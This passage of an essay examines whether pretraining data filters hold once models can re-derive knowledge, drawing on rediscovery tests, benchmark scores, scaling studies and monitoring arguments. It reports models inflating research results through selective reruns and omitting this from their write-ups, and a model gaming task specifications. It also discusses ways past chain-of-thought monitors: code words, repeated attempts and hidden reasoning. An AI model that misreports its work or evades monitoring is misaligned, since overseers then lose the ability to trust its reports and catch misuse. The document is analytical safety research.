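candidates in all. There are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible seeds, so the odds against any particular one turning up among the candidates by chance are about 3 × 10³⁶ to 1.

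This is checkable knowledge, because there are many candidates and an exact test for each. Testing a candidate takes 20 steps of the generator, so one computer running a billion steps a second could try them all in about two and a half hours. Anyone who had guessed the right generator could have solved the mystery by brute force years ago, but people lacked that hypothesis, and the published testimony pointed them to a wrong one. Forming it was abduction, though only of the ordinary sort that Zahavy already accepts language models can do, since 1990s random number generators are well known.

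The time at which somebody at the NSA started a program is a highly contingent fact. The model could recover it only because it could test its answer against the published seeds. If a filter had removed both the seeds and the curves, the model could not have reasoned its way to 01:52:34 on August 16.

### Reinventing a training method

Models from the same year did much worse at research where testing an idea is slow and expensive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a rediscovery test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for either model to have read about it. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

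GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for how much the method slowed training and leaving out what broke the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so this raises the best score even if the method is useless. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left them out of its write-up. Somebody trying to recover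 filtered knowledge from such a model would have to check its experiments carefully, and might not know how.

Carrying out SDPO was a large part of the difficulty, so the models' failure can't be explained simply by their not having read about it. Newer models that had almost certainly read the SDPO paper came out before Epoch AI finished its report. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method from memory, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. The gap between 15% and 100% therefore doesn't measure how well a filter would protect the idea.

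### Papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers on their findings, and the original researchers judged the papers and rejected both. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), members of the project recorded their predictions before the runs. A second model with different software failed in the same ways. Two questions are a small sample, but unpublished work suits such a test because it rules out leakage and the judges have studied the questions themselves.

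These projects differ from the mathematics mainly in how the researcher checks whether an idea is right. Lean can check a step of a proof in seconds, and testing a candidate seed takes a tiny fraction of a second. If a training run takes 50 processor-hours, a budget of 3,000 allows only 60 runs, each with a noisy result. Kirgis and colleagues' study had no automatic test, because the agents had to judge for themselves what would count as a good answer.

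Models do better at research with a precise target. One such task is to train a network to recognise small images with 94% accuracy in as little time as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that Claude Fable 5 was the strongest of three models at this task, but that it also exploited gaps in the rules.

A count of real discoveries fits this pattern only in part. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, used public records to check whether the pace of discovery had changed, taking January 2026 as the point where AI might begin to matter. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts any advance in public knowledge as a discovery. They found that the discovery of security flaws had sped up sharply and mathematics somewhat, while improvements in the efficiency of programs and algorithms had not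 sped up dramatically. HumanProgress reprints these findings in *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply*.

Security flaws are easy to check, since one can run an attack and see whether it works. Faster programs are also easy to check, so progress on them should have accelerated too if easy checking were all that mattered. Companies may have kept such improvements to themselves, a possibility METR raises about discoveries generally. The figure for mathematics also predates the October release and is surely too low now.

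### Noticing that something is missing

Users will often know what information a filtered model lacks and can ask about it, but a model working by itself would have to detect that something is missing. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, describes a test of a similar ability. An agent gets a sample of an unknown material, a program that simulates how heat passes through it, and the result of one heating experiment. It can design four more experiments, and then has to report properties such as the material's conductivity, with margins of error, and predict a measurement that it isn't allowed to make.

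In some versions, the simulator leaves out real physics, and the agent isn't told. The sample may contain a glued joint, for instance, or lose heat through its sides. Suppose a heater sends 1,000 watts per square metre into a slab 2 cm thick, and one face ends up 20 degrees hotter than the other. A simulator that knows nothing of losses gives a conductivity of

1,000 × 0.02 / 20 = 1.0

watts per metre per degree. If a tenth of the heat escapes on the way, the real value is about 0.9. Repeating the experiment gives 1.0 every time, with an ever narrower margin of error. To discover the mistake, the agent has to try something different, such as a different heating pattern, and take it seriously when the simulator can't fit both results.

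Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did this reliably at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models managed it only at their longest reasoning setting. In Shi and colleagues' puzzles, the experimenters told the models which conditions ruled out the obvious answer. Here the models had to find out for themselves that the accepted account was wrong, which is closer to what Zahavy says they can't do. They still had a large advantage over a filtered model, because glue, radiation and heat loss are in physics textbooks. They had to recognise which known effect was missing, while a thoroughly filtered model would never have heard of the effect it needed.

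ARC-AGI-3 tests a more basic version of the same ability. It puts a model into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to find out the rules and the goal by making moves. It loses marks for taking more moves than people need. At the launch in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1%. The November scores below are from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

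| 2026 | Model | Test set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Standard | Under 1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard, public games | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Model keeps its earlier reasoning, public games | 38.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

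The two July scores come from the same model. MINT Research explains that the standard set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and later dropped its older moves too. The score nearly tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise old moves instead of losing them. A model can therefore score low because the set-up discarded its earlier reasoning and moves.

The games need almost no outside knowledge, so filtering out virology would hardly affect a model's performance on them. The results suggest that a strong filtered model could still learn from experiments if somebody ran them. But unlike laboratory experiments, the games respond instantly and the same way every time. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models had trouble improving with experience at a more complex board game.

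### Forecasts, and whether to extend the trends

Several AI companies have predicted when AI would reason as well as the people who make discoveries. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI's Sam Altman said later that year that he expected an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Hassabis thought one was a few years away. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027.

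The date in Anthropic's forecast has arrived, and the forecast looks about right for mathematics. The rejected papers and the SDPO test are good evidence that it isn't yet right for most disciplines.

Recent measurements mostly favour the earlier dates. On November 22, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its models predict the company's own code after pretraining. Using that record, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, so something besides extra computation must have changed. OpenAI thinks a rapid series of further advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. However, the evidence for the faster decline is less than a year of data from one company on one kind of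 text.

Progress has also sped up on an index that combines many benchmarks. In Epoch AI's figures, the score rose 7 points in 18 months, from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 133 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024. It then rose 41 points in 26 months, to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A forecast made in 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated this rise.

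The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that people who extend today's trends will make the opposite mistake. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real work. He adds that the length of task that agents at OpenAI can complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

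OpenAI's own figures are less discouraging if a lower success rate is acceptable. *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so agents did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. A 35% success rate is good enough for a user who can recognise a right answer and doesn't mind several attempts.

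The fastest forecasts assume that AI will speed up its own development. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. As a rough illustration, suppose each improvement produces a further improvement a fifth as large. The total is then

1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25

times the first improvement, which is useful but no explosion. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He could also be right about the feedback and still see models overtake the best researchers, only later.

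The psychologist Steven Pinker has a different objection, which doesn't depend on dates. He argues that any intelligent system is limited because some knowledge comes only from observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the trend continues, later models will eventually exceed human intelligence. This is a good answer to anyone who expects progress to stop, but it doesn't explain how a model could learn the result of an experiment that nobody has described to it. GPT-6 Astra worked out what the heat simulator was missing, but it had a sample of the material and could order four experiments.

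## December 2026: how long filtering can be expected to hold

Some people expect re-derivation to make filtering useless. If a model can prove theorems that mathematicians couldn't prove for a century, it should have little trouble with facts that ordinary scientists found decades ago. Others see a filter as a delay, because anyone who wants the missing knowledge has to wait for a better model or pay for much more computation. Still others expect filters to last wherever the knowledge is contingent, since reasoning alone can't reveal the result of an experiment. Which view fits depends mostly on what the filter removed, and most filters remove derivable, checkable and contingent knowledge together.

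### A filter on pinhole photography

A pinhole camera is a box with a tiny hole in place of a lens and photographic paper at the back. Suppose a developer filters everything written about such cameras out of a model's training data, and a user asks the model how to build one 10 cm deep.

The model can work out roughly how big the hole should be. Light from a distant point goes straight through a hole of width *d* and makes a spot about *d* wide on the paper, so a smaller hole gives a sharper picture. But light also spreads out after passing through a narrow opening. For light of wavelength *λ*, this makes a spot about *λf*/*d* wide at a distance *f* behind the hole, and that spot grows as the hole shrinks. The two are equal when

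*d* = √(*λf*) = √(5.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.1) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ metres,

or 0.23 mm. A developer who leaves basic optics in the corpus hasn't protected this. For easy derivations like this one, the pessimists are already right.

Photographers normally make the hole about twice as wide. A model could discover that by writing a program that simulates the picture for 100 different widths and keeps the sharpest, so the best width is checkable knowledge. Trying 100 widths takes almost no compute. But a design with 20 settings that affect one another, each with 100 possible values, has 10⁴⁰ combinations, so a filter would delay a user until there is a model that can rule out nearly all of them by reasoning.

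The exposure time is contingent because it depends on how sensitive the manufacturer made the paper. The model can deduce that a camera twice as deep with the same hole needs four times the exposure, but not whether to start with ten seconds or ten minutes. No future model will do better without a measurement. The user can make that measurement on a sunny afternoon by uncovering a strip of paper a little at a time. So even a filter on contingent knowledge lasts only where experiments are slow, expensive or hard to do well.

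A photograph requires both the right hole and the right exposure. If the exposure is badly wrong, the paper comes out black or blank however good the hole is, so the filter's protection depends on the part that is hardest to recover. The AI proofs of 2026 had no equivalent of the exposure time, which is a reason not to extrapolate from them to a laboratory science.

Filtering looks weakest where most of a subject can be worked out by reasoning from foundations it shares with something useful. Casper and colleagues give the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A developer can't remove the premises needed for attack without making the model worse at defense.

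### U-shaped scaling

So far, filtering has mostly worked better on larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's removable modules, compared filtered and unfiltered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It measured how far through training the unfiltered model was when it could predict text from the filtered-out domain as well as the finished filtered model. That point came earlier in larger models.

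They suggest this is because a small model gets better at any subject mainly by learning how language works, which it can pick up from text about anything. On their account, a large model has already learned that, so most of its further progress in a subject comes from reading about the subject, which a filtered model can't do. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of words.

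Rathi and Radford, who measured the 7,000-fold slowdown, warn that the trend could reverse. Filtering would become more effective as models grow, but only up to a point, after which it would weaken because very capable models could learn a subject from the few samples the filter missed. They call this U-shaped scaling.

Suppose the year a certain bridge opened appears 5,000 times in a corpus. A filter that catches 98% of the documents leaves 100 copies. A small model that needs about 300 exposures to learn a fact won't learn this one, but a larger model that needs only 30 will, despite the filter. Larger models also train on more text. With a corpus ten times the size, the same filter leaves 1,000 copies, enough even for a model that needs 300 exposures. As model size increased, the filtered model's knowledge, as a share of the unfiltered model's, would fall at first and then rise.

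Rathi and Radford mention a second way this could happen, in which a search tool puts a few examples into the prompt and the model learns from them. O'Brien and colleagues had already found that filtered models make good use of information in the prompt.

The evidence on whether larger filtered models relearn from less text is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more text, contrary to what they had expected. The larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning but had further to catch up. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, a fixed amount of fine-tuning text restored less of the missing ability in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi found a slight trend the other way. Undoing filtering alone took 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at 1.03 billion.

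Text that a filter misses can weaken its effect. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters after removing the labels from half of the training data, and their filter let all unlabelled text through. The filtered models predicted the forget domains as well as an unfiltered model did 85% of the way through its training. Their filter was much leakier than anyone would choose to use, but a model that learned faster from each document might predict those domains equally well even with a better filter.

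Rathi and Radford call for measurements on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues haven't checked whether their trend continues at the frontier. Some open-weight models already have a trillion parameters, 200 times as many as the largest model Roland and colleagues trained. If the curve turns upwards between those sizes, the published experiments would not have shown it.

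Leakage could also produce a U-shaped curve, so the curve alone wouldn't prove that models had re-derived anything. The two problems need different remedies, because a more accurate filter would stop leakage but not re-derivation.

### More for a monitor to read

Even if scaling turns out to be U-shaped, Rathi and Radford think filtering would still be useful. A filtered model would have to reason at length about the forget domain before it could answer, and its chain of thought would give a monitoring program much more evidence than the user's question alone.

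Imagine a company that wants to keep baking powder secret and has a monitor read everything its model writes. A user asks about it in disguised terms. An unfiltered model can answer in a sentence. A filtered model has to consider which acids are edible, which of those come as dry powders, and how they react with bicarbonate. If the monitor has a 20% chance of recognising the subject from any one sentence, and the model needs ten sentences, the monitor catches it with probability

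1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

This assumes that the monitor's chance of catching each sentence is independent of the others, which is too optimistic. A user who gets the model to reason in code words may evade the monitor on all ten. False alarms also add up. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 1,000 would interrupt nearly one in ten harmless 100-sentence chains of thought.

The same argument came up in 2025, when a group of researchers proposed making unlearning harder to reverse by training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one. They knew that people would object that a capable model could simply re-derive what it had lost, and they had several answers:

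- Reasoning about a subject is harder without knowledge or experience of it.
- There will probably be a period in which models are dangerous enough to need unlearning but not yet able to re-derive what it removes.
- Some details, such as the security arrangements at a particular data centre, may be very hard to work out.
- Extra reasoning and tool use make an attempt easier to detect.

A reader doubted that the last of these was enough without other defences, arguing that if a monitor keeps stopping chains of thought that reach forbidden knowledge, one will eventually get past it, by luck or because the model has hidden its reasoning in innocent-looking text. One of the researchers replied that stopping a chain of thought puts no pressure on the model to hide anything unless the developer also uses the interruptions to train it.

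That seems right about the model, but it leaves out the user, who can reword the question and try again. If the monitor catches 89% of attempts, the chance that at least one in 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The reader's conclusion holds even if the model never learns to hide its reasoning. The company also has to notice repeated attempts and suspend the account.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a follow-up essay by one of the researchers, says that it will be easier to catch a model working out missing knowledge as long as models still reason in natural language. Monitoring may still miss short derivations, because a monitor can't read the unwritten reasoning that *Think Fast* measured.

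### After the weights are public

Monitoring depends on the developer running the model. A company that hosts its model can read the chain of thought, stop the model and ban the user. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computers, where no one else sees what it writes.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models. They say that once a model's weights are released, developers cannot monitor how people use it, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Rathi and Radford's reply therefore works only for hosted models, which need filtering less than open models do.

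A developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them. Suppose someone finds in 2028 that a model released in 2026 can re-derive some of the knowledge filtered from its training data. The weights haven't changed, but users can now give the model more time to reason, connect it to better tools, or fine-tune it on harmless mathematics to improve its reasoning. A filter on an open-weight model has to withstand all the methods people invent while copies are still in use. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set more cautious limits before an open release than before a hosted one.

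They also point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Long reasoning requires even more computing power. These requirements should deter some people, though computing costs tend to fall.

Maiwald and colleagues' protein models show that a filter can keep a model from inferring most of what was removed, yet do little to stop fine-tuning from restoring it. Protein sequences are largely contingent knowledge, since they record accidents of evolution. When the researchers removed only some families of proteins, a model lost ability mainly on those families, so it had apparently learned little about them from the others. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored most of the lost ability and took little compute, even for the largest model. Further training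 on permitted data also recovered part of one lost ability, but less than fine-tuning on the removed sequences did. Those sequences were public, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that society may need to control access to such data or to the models themselves.

### Turning a slowdown into years

A compute slowdown can be converted into a delay. Suppose a filter multiplies the training computation needed by *S*, and the effective computation behind the best models grows by a factor *g* every year. "Effective" means that better algorithms count as well as more hardware, so a method that halves the computation needed counts as a doubling. A filtered model then catches up with today's unfiltered one after *t* years, where *gᵗ* = *S*, so

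*t* = ln *S* / ln *g*.

For a slowdown of 7,000 and tenfold growth, that gives

ln 7,000 / ln 10 ≈ 3.8 years.

At fourfold growth it is 6.4 years. Both growth rates are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Compute slowdown | Basis | Delay at tenfold growth | Delay at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Filtering whole documents, 1.8 billion parameters | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 7,000 | Filtering tokens, 1.8 billion parameters | 3.8 years | 6.4 years |
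| 7,000,000 | Filtering tokens, with an assumed trend extended to a much larger model | 6.8 years | 11.4 years |

The delay depends only weakly on the exact slowdown. If the true slowdown were 700, the delay at tenfold growth would be only a year shorter.

The calculation could be too pessimistic because the slowdown grew with model size. The last row is based on the assumption that the slowdown grows with the square root of training computation. A model trained with a million times as much computation as Rathi and Radford's largest would then have a slowdown of 7,000 × 1,000, or 7 million. Training it would take about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, some eleven times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Rathi and Radford's trend would have to hold over six more orders of magnitude of computation, which can't be relied on.

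On the other hand, the slowdown measures only how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can use reasoning to work out what it doesn't recall. Models have become better reasoners through reinforcement learning and by spending more computation on each question, and a slowdown in pretraining doesn't account for either. In addition, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, their filter removes text *about* a subject and may miss text that makes a model better at the subject but seems unrelated to it.

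For derivable knowledge, 3.8 years is probably an overestimate, and for a narrow filter on a theorem it is surely a large one. For contingent knowledge, such as the exposure time, the formula has little meaning. The formula fits best where the filter leaves scattered traces of the knowledge and a larger model can infer more from them.

### A filter is only as good as the alternatives

A delay of several years also requires that nobody can download an equally good model trained without the filter. How long the delay lasts therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones and behind one another.

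Estimates of the gap vary with the method. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis using 17 benchmarks, put open models eight to ten months behind closed ones on benchmarks with private questions but only four to six months on those with public questions. The longer gap may be more realistic because developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

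Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting its work on the subject, describes open models as getting closer to the best proprietary ones. The earlier analysis found that the gap had been smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, so the gap hasn't shrunk steadily.

These gaps are short compared with the delays in the table. If a hosted model re-derived the contents of a filtered field tomorrow, a downloadable model that reasons about as well would probably follow within a year, and perhaps by spring. Developers would have little time to strengthen their filters, because using a better filter requires pretraining a new model.

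Competition between open-weight developers limits the benefit further. If only American developers filtered, anyone looking for the missing knowledge could download an unfiltered Chinese model that, by Raschka's figures, was three months ahead. If the best unfiltered open-weight model were a year behind the best filtered one, filtering would delay access to the knowledge by about a year at most, however large the compute slowdown. So filtering can provide the 3.8-year delay only if nearly all the leading open-weight developers filter the same subjects.

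### From an answer to a result

Getting the right information from a model doesn't guarantee success in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

Novices lack practical skill, among other things, and much of that skill was never written down, so a filter could not remove it. If lack of skill kept the novices in the trial from finishing, a filtered model that had to reconstruct its instructions by reasoning would presumably have helped them no more than the trial's models did.

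The trial doesn't show that AI help is useless, though. Suppose, as an illustration, that half the participants had help and that it doubled the completion rate from 10% to 20%. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 76 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 76) ≈ 0.057.

The true difference of 0.10 would be about 1.7 standard errors, so a trial of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time. The models are also a year and a half old, and today's models are much better at diagnosing a problem from a user's description.

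The result also applies only to novices. Trained scientists already have the practical skills, so written details may be all they are missing. A filter might do more to stop them than to stop beginners, who would probably fail anyway, but we can't tell from the trial.

### A harmless test with chess

Much of this uncertainty would go away if somebody trained a filtered model that reasons well and asked it about the missing material. Chess would be a good subject for such a test because it is harmless, easy to recognise in a corpus, and its questions can be sorted fairly cleanly into derivable, checkable and contingent ones. A model could derive from the rules that a king and one bishop can never checkmate a lone king. The quickest forced win from a given position is checkable, because a program can confirm it. The name "Sicilian Defence", for the opening in which Black answers the advance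 of the king's pawn with the queen's bishop's pawn, is contingent, because it doesn't follow from the rules.

The test could run as follows.

1. Sort the questions into derivable, checkable and contingent before training any model, so that the results can't influence the sorting.
2. Pretrain models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters, in pairs. One of each pair sees the full corpus and the other a corpus without chess.
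3. Add a few invented opening names to the filtered corpus, some in 10 documents, some in 100 and some in 1,000.
4. Give all the models the same reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Leave out chess, and don't use examples written by a model that knows the game.
5. Put the rules in the prompt, switch off search tools, and ask every question several times with different limits on reasoning, from none at all to 100,000 tokens. Repeat the test with the models allowed to run programs.

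The main result would be how much of the gap reasoning closes. Suppose that without reasoning the unfiltered model answers 80% of the derivable questions correctly and the filtered one 10%, and that with long reasoning the figures are 90% and 60%. The gap has shrunk from 70 points to 30, so reasoning has closed

(70 − 30) / 70 ≈ 57%

of it. If that share rose steeply with model size, filters on derivable knowledge would have little time left. If it stayed flat, the people who expect re-derivation to defeat filtering would have some explaining to do.

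The contingent questions would reveal leakage. A model can't deduce that a chess opening is called the "Sicilian", so a filtered model that knew the names of many openings must have read them somewhere. The invented names would show how few missed documents a model of each size needs to learn a name, and U-shaped scaling depends on that number.

A company could afford to pretrain the models. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its top speed, or roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Each 7-billion-parameter model would then cost about $20,000 and each 70-billion-parameter model about $2 million, before any reinforcement learning. A university might be able to afford the smaller ones. Even the largest pair would reason less well than frontier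 models, which train on far more text.

Chess also doesn't involve slow, noisy experiments, so a good score wouldn't show that a model could recover laboratory knowledge. A second round could filter out knowledge of how to dye wool with plants. Some of the chemistry can be derived, but dyers found the quantities and temperatures by trial and error. The researchers could then have people follow the model's recipes and count the failed batches before the colour comes out right.
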